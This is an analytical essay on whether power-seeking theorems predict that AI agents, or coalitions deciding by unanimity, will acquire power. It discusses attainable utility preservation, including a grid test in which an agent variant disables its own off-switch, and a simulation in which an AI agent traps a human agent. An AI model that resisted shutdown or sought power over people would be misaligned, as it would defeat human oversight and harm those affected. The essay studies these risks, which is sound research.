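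Proposition 4 gives a condition, *permuted interiority*, under which a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger of two option sets. The condition holds when the smaller set, after its outcomes are relabelled, lies inside the larger one without touching its edge. Suppose the council is about to allocate the plot by the lottery (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). It offers to let the coalition set the three probabilities instead, provided that the probability of a garden is at most 0.4. Swapping gardens and libraries turns the old lottery into (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which lies inside the new set. An agent whose favourite outcome is a library or a vacant plot could get it for certain by accepting, so if ties have probability zero, a random agent accepts with a probability of at least 2/3. The gardener would veto the offer, because the chance of a garden would fall from 0.7 to at most 0.4.

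Many positions remain unranked even with relabelling. Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking can predict random agents' choices for every distribution of their goals. Tarsney proves this with two decision trees. In one, the agent can eliminate one outcome, which leaves the others equally likely. In the other, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

With three outcomes, eliminating one gives each of the other two a probability of 0.5, while boosting one gives it a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.2. The gardener would rather boost, because that gives a garden a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5. A member who is happy with anything except a vacant plot would rather eliminate, because that gives an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.8. Tarsney calls agents "hard to please" if they dislike most outcomes and "easy to please" if they like most of them.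 His conditions on random goals allow a population in which almost every agent is hard to please, and one in which almost every agent is easy to please. Any ranking that puts one tree above the other fails to predict the choices of one of these populations.

The same problem affects a measure Tarsney considers, which takes the highest probability the agent could give to each set of outcomes and averages these probabilities over all sets. In the three-outcome case, the average is 0.6875 for eliminating and 0.65 for boosting, so the measure ranks eliminating higher, although hard-to-please agents would choose boosting. POWER can rank every pair of states only because its distribution of goals is fixed in advance, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking. If utilities are independent and uniform, average attainable utility is 0.625 for eliminating and 0.6 for boosting. If every agent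 has the gardener's utilities or a permutation of them, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks these gaps matter less for an agent that has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get its favourite outcome whatever its goal is. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utilities change continuously with the available lotteries. He expects the instrumental convergence thesis to predict much less in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet private life.

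A coalition is also more likely to agree as the new set of options comes closer to including every possible outcome. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, and the coalition can give up a guaranteed outcome for a free choice among the other 99. If the members' goals are independent and uniform, each member choosing alone would accept with probability 0.99. All members would accept with probability 0.90 in a coalition of ten, and 0.37 in a coalition of a hundred.

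But a coalition can have near-absolute power without each member having it. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that any one of them could get a different order by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He notes that if people want different things and won't defer, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. The gardener and the librarian could jointly control everything on their plot, and at least one would still not get what they want.

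### From useful power to pursued power

Thorstad doubts that theorems of this kind support the fear that AI agents will take power from humanity. One reason is that the claim that power would help achieve many goals (*goal realisation*) does not imply that many agents would pursue it (*goal pursuit*). For example, money would help him achieve his goals, but he refuses to rob a bank to get it.

Defenders can reply that POWER is defined over complete reward functions, not over the separate things an agent cares about. If Thorstad's reward function includes fairness and other people's welfare, his best plan already weighs the harm of robbery against the value of the money. An optimal agent pursues whatever best realises its whole reward function, so for such an agent the two claims no longer differ. However, this reply doesn't work for a coalition that decides by unanimity, because it has no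 single reward function. A member who cares about fairness can veto the robbery no matter how much the others would gain.

Thorstad also argues that the fear requires what he calls *catastrophic goal pursuit*, in which agents pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He notes that he is glad to receive a monthly salary, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. With independent uniform rewards, an agent that can already reach nine end states gains only 1/110 in POWER from a tenth, so it would give up little to get it. Defenders can point to agents that start with much less, since going from one end state to 99 raises POWER from 0.5 to 0.99, which could justify a large risk. Tarsney makes a similar point about absolute power, though he adds that agents may decline to seek it if their prospects are already very good or the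 drawbacks of seeking it are very large.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern shutdown and keeping options open, while their step from there to accumulating resources is a conjecture. Having more POWER means being better placed to achieve one's goals, whether these are to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. In an earlier version of the critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also argues that an agent that regards shutdown as the best outcome could seek power in this sense by shutting itself down.

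### Dreamland

The results about shutdown depend on how finely the model divides the world into states. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states there but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could make every state in Dreamland harmless, for example by having the agent count sheep.

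Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

The second possibility seems more plausible, and the same problem arises for coalitions. Suppose the gardener and the librarian can trade a permit that allows a garden or a library for one that allows a fence in any of 100 colours. If the rewards for these 102 outcomes are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, a fence is the best outcome with probability 100/102, or about 98 per cent. Yet both members would refuse the trade, because neither cares about fences. Defenders can avoid this result by counting two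 outcomes as different only if the agents in question are likely to care about the difference. Life outside Dreamland would then still offer more options than counting sheep for many plausible goals. But this assumes something about what those agents care about, and Thorstad thinks a strong conclusion about power-seeking needs such assumptions.

### What a count of permutations can predict

Thorstad's last objection is that counting permutations reveals little about how an actual agent will behave. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, a crime would have the highest value in a larger share of the permutations, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

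In the 2024 version, Thorstad considers two interpretations of the count. It might describe how an agent with given beliefs about its rewards will behave, but such an agent maximises expected reward according to its beliefs, and permutations of those beliefs give it no further reason to act. Or the count might indicate how easily designers or a training environment could have produced an agent with different goals, but the theorem doesn't establish this claim about training.

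Turner and Prasad Tadepalli conjecture in a follow-up paper that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this conjecture goes well beyond their formal results and needs a separate argument. Turner and colleagues had already granted that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warned that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

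Thorstad's own optimism also depends on the assumption that training will teach very capable agents enough about morality to avoid disempowering humanity. In support, he reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave moral reasons, so it can recognise the objection, but an answer in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act while pursuing a goal over many steps.

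Defenders can instead treat the count as a way to reason about an agent whose goals are unknown. Tarsney argues that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, although he doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI agents will be anything like random. Defenders can also rely on cases of inclusion, where no goal's attainable utility falls, so no count is needed.

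The case for counting permutations is even weaker for a coalition whose designers know what its members want. The designers can calculate each member's attainable utility before and after an acquisition, so they can see a loss for the gardener even if the average rises.

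## Measuring a coalition's power goal by goal

When designers know what a coalition's members want, they can list the members' attainable utilities instead of averaging over unknown goals. For a coalition of n members in state s, this list is the *attainable-utility vector*:

V(s) = (V₁(s), V₂(s), …, Vₙ(s)), where Vᵢ(s) = max over π of E_π(uᵢ).

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and E_π(uᵢ) is member i's expected utility if the coalition follows π from s. Each entry is calculated as if one member alone directed the whole coalition.

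Suppose the coalition owns ten plots. A library can stand on any of them, but a garden needs good soil, which only four plots have. The gardener in sole charge could plant four gardens, and the librarian in sole charge could build ten libraries, so the vector is (4, 10). If a neighbour gives them two more plots with good soil, the vector becomes (6, 12). By Tarsney's result on inclusion, no entry can fall as long as the old options remain. An exchange of land gives up some old options, so it can raise one entry and lower another.

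Separate entries also make a decision easier to explain. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that destroys a vase. If the robot has a single value function, an engineer asking why it didn't swerve might learn only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate values, the engineer could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5 per cent more likely. The engineer could then dispute either that estimate or how much weight the robot gave to the risk.

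### Four ways to compare two vectors

One could approve a move if every entry of the vector rises, if the sum rises, if the smallest entry rises, or if the product rises. The gift of two plots passes all four tests. The tests give conflicting results for the exchanges below, where the coalition trades its ten plots for a different estate each time.

| New estate | Vector (was 4, 10) | Every entry | Sum (was 14) | Smallest entry (was 4) | Product (was 40) |
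|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 plots, 3 with good soil | (3, 12) | One falls | Rises to 15 | Falls to 3 | Falls to 36 |
| 7 plots, 5 with good soil | (5, 7) | One falls | Falls to 12 | Rises to 5 | Falls to 35 |
| 7 plots, 6 with good soil | (6, 7) | One falls | Falls to 13 | Rises to 6 | Rises to 42 |

Checking whether every entry rises doesn't require comparing utility between members. If each garden counts as three units of utility instead of one, the gardener's entries triple, but they still rise and fall in the same cases.

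The sum requires a common unit. If each garden counts as three units, the sum starts at 22, falls to 21 with the first estate and rises to 25 with the third, which reverses both verdicts. Dividing the sum by the number of members gives the average attainable utility over the coalition's own goals, so this test is the closest of the four to POWER.

Using the smallest entry requires a common zero as well as a common unit, because it depends on which member is worse off. At three units per garden, the coalition starts at (12, 10). The librarian is now worse off, and all three exchanges lower the smallest entry.

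Comparing products doesn't require a common unit, because tripling one member's utility triples every product and leaves their ranking unchanged. Each member needs a zero that keeps the entries positive, and the choice of zero can change the ranking. If the gardener's utility counts only gardens beyond the first two, the product starts at 20, and the second estate raises it to 21 instead of lowering it.

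These choices of unit and zero are hard to justify from the members' preferences alone. Hayes and colleagues note that if the objectives are goods traded on an open market, their prices can serve as the weights in a sum. The librarian's satisfaction in gardens has no market price. Hayes and colleagues also object to engineers choosing the weights, because this lets engineers settle questions that belong to others, such as how a government managing a reservoir should balance irrigation against flood risk.

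*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI agents maximise a measure combining many people's power to achieve a wide variety of possible goals. The measure is averse to inequality, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less power. This puts it between the sum and the smallest entry. It still requires comparisons between people, and a large enough gain for some could outweigh a loss for others, which a unanimity rule would not allow.

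### What the members can reach together

The vector also doesn't show how well the members can do at the same time. Suppose the coalition has one plot of land, which can hold either a garden or a library. The garden gives the two members utilities (1, 0), and the library gives them (0, 1). The attainable-utility vector is (1, 1), but no policy gives both members 1. The coalition can reach any profile on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) by tossing a weighted coin, and these are its *jointly feasible* profiles. If it tosses a fair coin, the realised profile is (0.5, 0.5).

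Suppose the council also permits a small library with a walled garden, which gives each member 0.8. The vector remains (1, 1), because either member in sole charge would still choose a full garden or a full library. But if the coalition builds the new design instead of tossing a coin, the realised profile rises to (0.8, 0.8). Both members gain, although none of the four tests shows an improvement. The vector can also rise without both members gaining, as when influence over the council raised both entries but the coalition used it only for the gardener.

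*Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which trains agents with a separate reward for each objective, works with the jointly feasible profiles. Hayes and colleagues define a policy's value as a vector of its expected discounted rewards on each objective. All the entries of this *value vector* come from the same policy, whereas each entry of the attainable-utility vector may come from a different policy. Value vectors only partially rank policies, and the *Pareto front* is the set of Pareto optimal policies.

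Since the Pareto front can be very large, researchers often look for a *coverage set*, which contains at least one best policy for every utility function that the users might apply to the value vectors. A *convex coverage set* contains at least one best policy for every weighted sum of the values. If the gardener has weight w and the librarian 1 − w, a garden scores w, a library 1 − w and the combined building 0.8. The combined building is best when w is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the convex coverage set must include all three choices. The attainable-utility vector uses only the weights w = 1 and w = 0, and the combined building isn't best at either.

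If the combined building gave each member only 0.4, neither a garden nor a library would be better for both, but a fair coin toss between them would be. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls such a lottery between policies a *mixture policy*. It explains that by mixing policies from a convex coverage set, an agent can always do better than a policy whose value lies below the surface that the set defines. This saves computation because the agent doesn't have to store every compromise separately.

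Mixing is not always acceptable, though. Hayes and colleagues observe that patients would probably object to doctors choosing their medicines at random. They also distinguish between averaging results before applying a utility function and applying the function to each result before averaging. Suppose the coalition wants to maximise the utility of its worse-off member. The coin toss scores 0.5 if the coalition averages each member's results first, but 0 if it scores each outcome first, because one member always gets nothing. The combined building scores 0.4 either way, so it is worse than the coin toss under the first method and better under the second.

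One can also measure the size of the whole set of compromises. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses *hypervolume*, the volume of the region between a chosen reference point and the Pareto front. With (0, 0) as the reference point and coin tosses allowed, adding the building that gives each member 0.8 increases the hypervolume from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the attainable-utility vector stays the same. But hypervolume depends on the reference point, much as the product depends on each member's zero. A larger hypervolume also doesn't guarantee that the coalition will choose a profile that is better for everyone.

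### Penalising changes in attainable utility

Designers can also use attainable utilities to limit an agent's effects on its surroundings. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) develops a method called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), first published in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). AUP rewards an agent for completing a task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve other goals, called *auxiliary goals*.

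Turner's motivating example is a factory robot whose designers made a mistake in its reward function. They can correct the function later, but by then the robot may have broken expensive equipment. The designers may be unable to write down the correct goal in full, but broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that stays able to achieve other goals may also stay able to achieve the correct one.

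For an action a in state s, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals, Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal i if the agent takes action a first, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. If each auxiliary goal is an axis, the penalty is the distance between two attainable-utility vectors, measured along the axes. The agent then maximises

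R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the severity of the penalty. Scale(s) is usually the total attainable utility after doing nothing, which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards as a whole.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are those of the gardener and the librarian, and an agent with ten plots of good soil can accept two more. The vector would go from (10, 10) to (12, 12), so the penalty is 4 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, Turner's default, accepting the plots subtracts 0.134 from the task reward. Losing two plots would subtract the same amount. AUP therefore discourages acquisitions that raise every entry of the vector, even though each member would welcome them if it were in sole charge.

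Turner penalises increases because an agent about to be shut down can increase its attainable utility for almost any goal by preventing the shutdown. He tested this in a small grid environment where the agent could disable its own off-switch on the way to its goal. A version of AUP that penalised only decreases disabled the switch, while the full version did not.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP uses an auxiliary reward to protect the agent's own options. These may differ from the options of the people the agent affects. The coalition's vector has the same limitation, because the librarian's entry measures what the coalition could do under the librarian's direction, not what the librarian could do without the coalition.

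*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent can move and create or destroy cells. Its tasks were to create grey cells in marked areas or to remove red cells. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which did not affect its task reward.

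They used a single auxiliary goal, which they generated automatically. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning its attainable utility for this reward, and then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty. The researchers compared it with an agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO, for five million steps without a penalty. They tried four tasks, generally with four sets of eight environments each, and averaged the results over five training runs per set.

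AUP did best on the least predictable of these tasks, in which new yellow cells appeared at random. It earned 111 per cent of the PPO agent's reward with 39 per cent of its side effects. In a simpler task without these cells, AUP's side effects were 27.8 per cent of PPO's. When the environment contained more green cells, AUP's side effects were 63 per cent of PPO's, and it also earned less reward. On the task of removing red cells, AUP eliminated only about a quarter of the side effects, and a simpler penalty for any change from the starting state did much better. The researchers evaluated the agents in the environments where they had trained, so these figures don't measure how well the behaviour would carry over to new ones.

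Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary goal was enough because attainable utilities for different goals are strongly correlated. If they are right, the entries of a coalition's vector will often rise and fall together, so its members will often agree about which positions are better. But the experiment doesn't measure this correlation directly. It also concerns damage, which can harm many goals at once, so it gives less reason to expect agreement about exchanges that help some goals and hurt others.

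### When the other members also act

In a write-up of a project that Turner mentored, Stavrianos imagines someone working with a team. This person could achieve the most if their colleagues asked what they wanted and did it. Each entry of the attainable-utility vector assumes such colleagues. Stavrianos instead defines a player's power as the most the player can expect to achieve given the strategies the others actually follow, averaged over the player's possible goals.

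He applies this definition to *constant-sum games*, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Each player's power is at least the reward the player already expects, because the player can always keep the same strategy. The players' powers therefore add up to at least that total, and they equal it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

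Suppose the gardener and the librarian each show one side of a coin to decide who gets the plot. The gardener wins if the coins match, and the librarian wins if they don't. If both always show heads, the gardener wins and has power 1, but the librarian also has power 1, because it could win by showing tails. If both choose a side at random, neither can raise its chance of winning above 1/2, so their powers add up to 1. Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents improve, because they make fewer mistakes for each other to exploit. The coalition's attainable-utility vector is (1, 1) in both cases, because each member's entry is calculated as if that member controlled both coins.

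Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured how the power of one simulated agent varied with another's position. Agent H represented a human, and agent A represented a powerful AI. For each of many randomly drawn reward functions, H learned its best policy while A moved at random. The researchers then froze H's policy and let A learn its best policy against it. They used this order because they assumed a powerful AI would learn much faster than a human. They defined each agent's POWER in a state as its normalised average future reward from that state, taken over pairs of reward functions for the two agents.

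Each agent could be in any of the maze's 31 cells, so there were 961 joint positions. The researchers drew the agents' rewards for these positions independently, so their goals were unrelated. In one comparison, with a discount factor of 0.1 and H in the same cell both times, H had POWER 0.680 when A was in a corridor and 0.653 when A was at a junction, where A had more ways to go. Across all joint positions, the correlation between the agents' POWERs was about −0.54, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. Most of this came from H's POWER changing with A's position, because A's POWER hardly depended on where H was.

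With a discount factor of 0.99, which made the agents care much more about distant rewards, the correlation was about −0.32. Harris and simonsdsuo then prevented the agents from occupying the same cell. For the short-sighted agents, the correlation weakened from −0.54 to −0.45, because both had less POWER when they were adjacent and blocked each other. For the far-sighted agents, it strengthened from −0.32 to −0.45. A could now trap H in a dead-end corridor, and A's POWER was highest where it could do this.

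These experiments show that unrelated goals can lead to conflict over positions, but their design contributes to the conflict. H never adapts to what A has learned. Each joint position also has its own reward, so H faces a new set of rewards whenever A moves, even if the two can pass through each other. The researchers say they based their conclusions on examples rather than a systematic investigation, and they note that real rewards are often sparser than the uniform ones they used.

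A coalition member can be in a better position than H. Under a unanimity rule, the librarian can veto a move that would let the gardener block every library, whereas H can only keep following a policy it learned before A began to optimise. But if one member can act without the others' consent, giving that member more options may hurt the others, even when the coalition as a whole could do more for each of them.

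## Free disposal and the costs of having more

Premise 1 holds that after an acquisition the coalition can still do everything it could do before. The usual reason for believing this is what economists call *free disposal*, the assumption that an owner can leave anything it acquires unused, or throw it away, at no cost.

Border (2000), in *Brief Notes on the Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie Model of an Economy*, states the free disposal assumption for production. A production plan y lists the amount of each commodity, negative for inputs and positive for outputs, and Y is the set of plans an economy can carry out. Under free disposal, if y is in Y, then so is y − z for every list z with no negative entries. Suppose the coalition can turn one plot and ten bags of seed into one garden, written (−1, −10, 1). Then it can also use twelve bags to make one garden, written (−1, −12, 1), because it can throw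 two of them away.

*Free Disposal* (Bergstrom, 2018) uses a scene from *Through the Looking-Glass* to show how the free disposal assumption can fail. A sheep sells Alice eggs at fivepence farthing for one and twopence for two, but a customer who buys two must eat both. Alice buys one because the eggs might not be nice. Without the sheep's condition, she could have bought two, eaten one and saved threepence farthing.

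Economists pair free disposal, which concerns what owners can do, with an assumption about what owners want. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) calls preferences over two goods *monotone* if having at least as much of both is always at least as good and having more of both is always better. Preferences are *strongly monotone* if more of either good alone is also an improvement. The gardener's preferences over gardens and libraries are monotone but not strongly monotone, because the gardener doesn't care about an extra library. Someone with an ideal bundle has preferences of neither kind. If a member's ideal is three gardens and three libraries, having five of each is worse than having three.

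Together the two assumptions give the rule that more is never worse. Let w be the bundle a member owns, u the utility of the bundle it uses, and V(w) the best it can do with what it owns. Under free disposal,

V(w) = max of u(x) over all bundles x with 0 ≤ x ≤ w.

Adding to w gives a member more bundles to choose from, so V never falls, even for a member with an ideal bundle. If u is also monotone, the member has no reason to discard anything, and V rises whenever w contains more of both goods. Having more of a particular good doesn't lower V if the member either doesn't mind using more of it or can discard it freely.

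Bergstrom gives a similar condition for markets. A commodity has a negative price if people must pay others to take it. This can't happen in a competitive equilibrium, where supply balances demand, if at least one consumer who still wants more of something isn't harmed by the commodity, or if at least one firm can dispose of any amount of it without using other inputs or producing other outputs. A unanimity rule is more demanding, because any member burdened by the new resource can stop the coalition from accepting it.

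### Upkeep and lost opportunities

Suppose a neighbour offers a greenhouse to the coalition, whose two members are a gardener and a librarian. Keeping it would lower each member's utility by 1 unit, but it would also give the gardener 5 units of benefit and the librarian none. The gardener would gain 5 − 1 = 4 units overall and the librarian would lose 1, so the librarian vetoes the gift.

Demolishing the greenhouse may not solve the problem. If demolition leaves each member 0.3 worse off than before, a librarian in sole charge would still demolish it at once and bear that loss. The old position is no longer in the option set, so premise 1 is false.

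Acquiring something also has an *opportunity cost*, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same time or money. If the coalition's only builder spends a season draining a marsh for two gardens instead of building a library, the changes are (+2, −1). *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, gives two examples with a single agent. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop to hoard resources.

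Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would acquire resources at much lower cost. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the agent's costs are low means assuming something about its desires. The same upkeep can therefore be a cost to one member of a coalition and not to another. For example, a gardener who enjoys mending greenhouses might not mind the upkeep that the librarian resents.

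Gallow also points out that a longer menu takes longer to think about, so it can be rational to prefer a curated list. A coalition that compares building designs two at a time must make 45 comparisons for ten designs and 190 for twenty. If the extra designs are hardly better than the old ones, both members may prefer not to see them.

### Rivals and markets that react

An option can do harm even if it takes no resources to keep, because other agents may behave differently once the coalition has it. Suppose the coalition's land has a river behind it and a rival in front. If the rival stays away, each member gets 3. If the rival attacks and there is no bridge across the river, the coalition has to fight, and each member gets 0. If there is a bridge, the coalition can retreat, which gives each member 1. The rival gains 1 if the coalition retreats, loses 1 if the coalition fights, and gets 0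 by staying away.

With a bridge, the coalition would retreat if attacked, because retreating gives each member 1 and fighting gives each 0. The rival foresees this and attacks, so each member gets 1. Without a bridge, the coalition would have to fight, so the rival stays away and each member gets 3. Both members would therefore refuse a free bridge.

The example follows a 1966 passage by the economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in Pecorino's *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes*. An enemy who expects you to run may keep advancing, but if you burn your bridge, "he has a new calculation to make". The bridge adds an action, retreating, but removes an outcome, because the coalition can no longer keep its land in peace. Tarsney's result about larger option sets still holds, since the set of outcomes hasn't grown. But his decision trees give each chance event a predetermined probability, and here the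 probability of an attack depends on which options the coalition has. Counting the coalition's actions therefore isn't enough to tell which option set is larger.

The rival also has to know that the bridge is gone. If it believes with probability q that the coalition has no bridge, it expects to gain (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q by attacking, so it attacks whenever q is below 1/2. A coalition that burned its bridge in secret might therefore have to fight and get a payoff of 0.

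Money can do similar harm in bargaining. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, so he would lose money at any higher price. A seller who knows this, and would rather accept $16,000 than keep the house, has to accept it. Schelling says that financial resources, physical strength and the ability to withstand losses "often have a contrary value" in bargaining. For instance, a government that can't collect taxes may receive help that others would deny it if it controlled its own resources.

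These tactics are risky. Schelling notes that the seller might pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) that a commitment that is easy to reverse won't win large concessions, and that two sides that make incompatible, irreversible commitments may both suffer.

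A coalition's internal disagreements sometimes serve as a commitment. Schelling observes that American negotiators have a firmer position when Congress has limited what they may concede and won't meet again in time to change the law. Suppose retreating across the bridge would give the librarian 2, because the books can be moved, but the gardener −1, because the gardens can't. The gardener would rather fight and get 0. If the coalition stays unless both members agree to leave, and the rival knows this, the rival won't attack. The bridge then does no harm, although it would harm a coalition whose members both preferred retreating to fighting.

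*Immiserizing Growth* (Bhagwati, 1958) described how a market's reaction to a country's growth can harm that country. *Immiserizing Growth in Expanding Economies* (Dinopoulos, 2005) explains that a trading country whose productive capacity grows can become worse off if its terms of trade, the amount of imports that a unit of exports buys, deteriorate enough.

Suppose a coalition of 100 farms exports all its lavender, and the price of a basket is 16 − Q/100, where Q is the total number of baskets sold. If each farm sells 10 baskets, the price is 6 and each farm earns 60. If new land lets each farm grow and sell 12 baskets, the price falls to 4 and each farm earns only 48. If only one farm then threw away its two extra baskets, the price would rise to just 4.02, and that farm would earn 40.20. If all the farms did so, each would earn 60 again.

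The coalition as a whole could dispose of the extra lavender, but no farm has a reason to do so alone. The new land does no harm if the farms can agree to limit their sales, but otherwise all of them would vote against it. The economist Harry Johnson later gave an example of a country that can't influence its terms of trade but still loses from growth because it has a tariff. In both cases, the country could use its new capacity better than it does under its existing markets and policies.

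### Flexibility and temptation

A larger set of options can also be better or worse because of how the agent will choose from it later. Economists study this by asking which *menus* an agent prefers, where a menu is a set of options the agent will later choose from.

David Kreps, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), considers agents that never prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it. Under a further condition, he shows that such an agent behaves as if it were unsure of its own future tastes. Its value for a menu A is

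U(A) = Σ max of u(x, s) over x in A,

where the sum runs over possible future tastes s, and u(x, s) includes the weight the agent gives to each. Suppose the gardener has to choose a permit now and plant next year, and is equally likely to want roses or cacti by then. Getting the preferred plant is worth 1 and getting the other is worth 0. A permit for roses alone is worth 1/2, and so is a permit for cacti alone, but a permit for either is worth 1. If the gardener already knew which plant it would want, the permit for either would be worth no more than the permit for that plant.

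Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), allow an agent to prefer the smaller menu. They give it two functions, u for how it ranks options when nothing tempts it and v for how tempting each option is. Its value for a menu is

U(A) = max of [u(x) + v(x)] over x in A − max of v(y) over y in A.

The agent later chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the temptation value, v, of the most tempting option on the menu minus that of the option the agent chooses.

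Suppose the librarian is saving to buy books. A credit card would add the option of spending the money on a feast. Saving has u = 3 and v = 0, while the feast has u = 1 and v = 1. Without the card, the menu is worth 3. With the card, the librarian still saves, because 3 + 0 is more than 1 + 1, but the menu is worth only 3 − 1 = 2. If the feast were more tempting, with v = 4, the librarian would choose it, and the menu would be worth (1 + 4) − 4 = 1.

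When the librarian resists, the outcome is the same with and without the card, but the utility falls from 3 to 2. So Premise 2 is false for this member, whose utility depends on the menu as well as the outcome. When the librarian gives in, the old outcome is still available, but the librarian no longer chooses it. Tarsney's assumption that agents will keep maximising the same utility at every later choice rules out this second case.

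If the card would tempt both members in the same way, both would refuse it. If it would tempt only the librarian, and the gardener had a good use for it, the librarian would veto it even though the gardener wanted it. Both might welcome the card if they were unsure what they would need next year and had little trouble resisting feasts.

### What one member cannot throw away

Border's condition applies to the aggregate production set, which combines the plans of all enterprises. It implies that the economy as a whole can discard goods, but not that each person can discard goods that others control.

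Suppose the coalition acquires a well that supplies up to ten units of water a day, and the gardener controls the pump. Each unit is worth 1 to the gardener. Pumping more than six units floods the library downhill, which lowers the librarian's utility from 5 to 2. The coalition as a whole has free disposal, because it can leave any amount of water in the ground. The librarian's attainable utility is therefore still 5, since a librarian in sole charge would pump six units or fewer. But because the gardener controls the pump, all ten units are pumped, and the gardener gains 10 while the librarian loses 3.

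A veto over the pump would protect the librarian. The coalition would then pump six units, and the changes would be (+6, 0). A veto only over accepting the well would be worse for the gardener, because the librarian would refuse the well.

### Split coalitions and united refusals

In some of these cases the members disagree about the resource, and in others they all refuse it. The difference matters under a unanimity rule, especially if the coalition already owns the resource.

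| Acquisition | Change for each member | If someone offers it | If the coalition already has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse with upkeep | (+4, −1) | The librarian vetoes it | The gardener vetoes its removal |
| Well under the gardener's control | (+10, −3) | The librarian vetoes it | The gardener vetoes its closure |
| Bridge that invites an attack | (−2, −2) | Both refuse it | Both agree to burn it |
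| Land for more lavender, with no limit on sales | −12 for each farm | All refuse it | All agree to give it up |
| Credit card that tempts both | (−1, −1) | Both refuse it | Both agree to cancel it |

Members disagree about the greenhouse and the well because one of them gets the benefits and the other bears much of the burden. The coalition will never add a greenhouse or remove one it already has, so the outcome depends on its history, as it does for Wentworth's pizza committee. The gardener might be able to change this by compensating the librarian. If they have a currency and both value each unit of it at one unit of utility, any payment between 1 and 4 would leave both better off with the greenhouse than without it.

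No such payment would make the bridge acceptable, because neither member gains anything from it that could compensate the other. Despite their conflicting goals, the members agree to refuse it. An agent with a single goal would refuse the bridge for the same reason. None of these refusals requires any member to think that owning more is bad in itself.

### Cost-free power

A defender of the argument could exclude these cases by counting something as a resource only if having it is free of all costs. Gallow objects to a similar definition of power, as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. More power is then useful by definition, but cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and we shouldn't conclude from this that superintelligent AI will use birthday candles.

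Gallow's objection is even more serious for a coalition. Costs depend on an agent's ends, so a resource would be cost-free only if it had no costs for any member. The claim that no member objects to acquiring it would then follow almost immediately from the definition. For single agents with randomly selected desires, Gallow finds that rationality creates some bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but he finds no such bias towards acquiring resources.

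Tarsney replies that his propositions about larger option sets are elementary but not tautologies, except perhaps in the sense that all mathematical truths are. He thinks they may be useful approximations, like Good's theorem and results about infinitely repeated games, which are informative even though no real game lasts forever.

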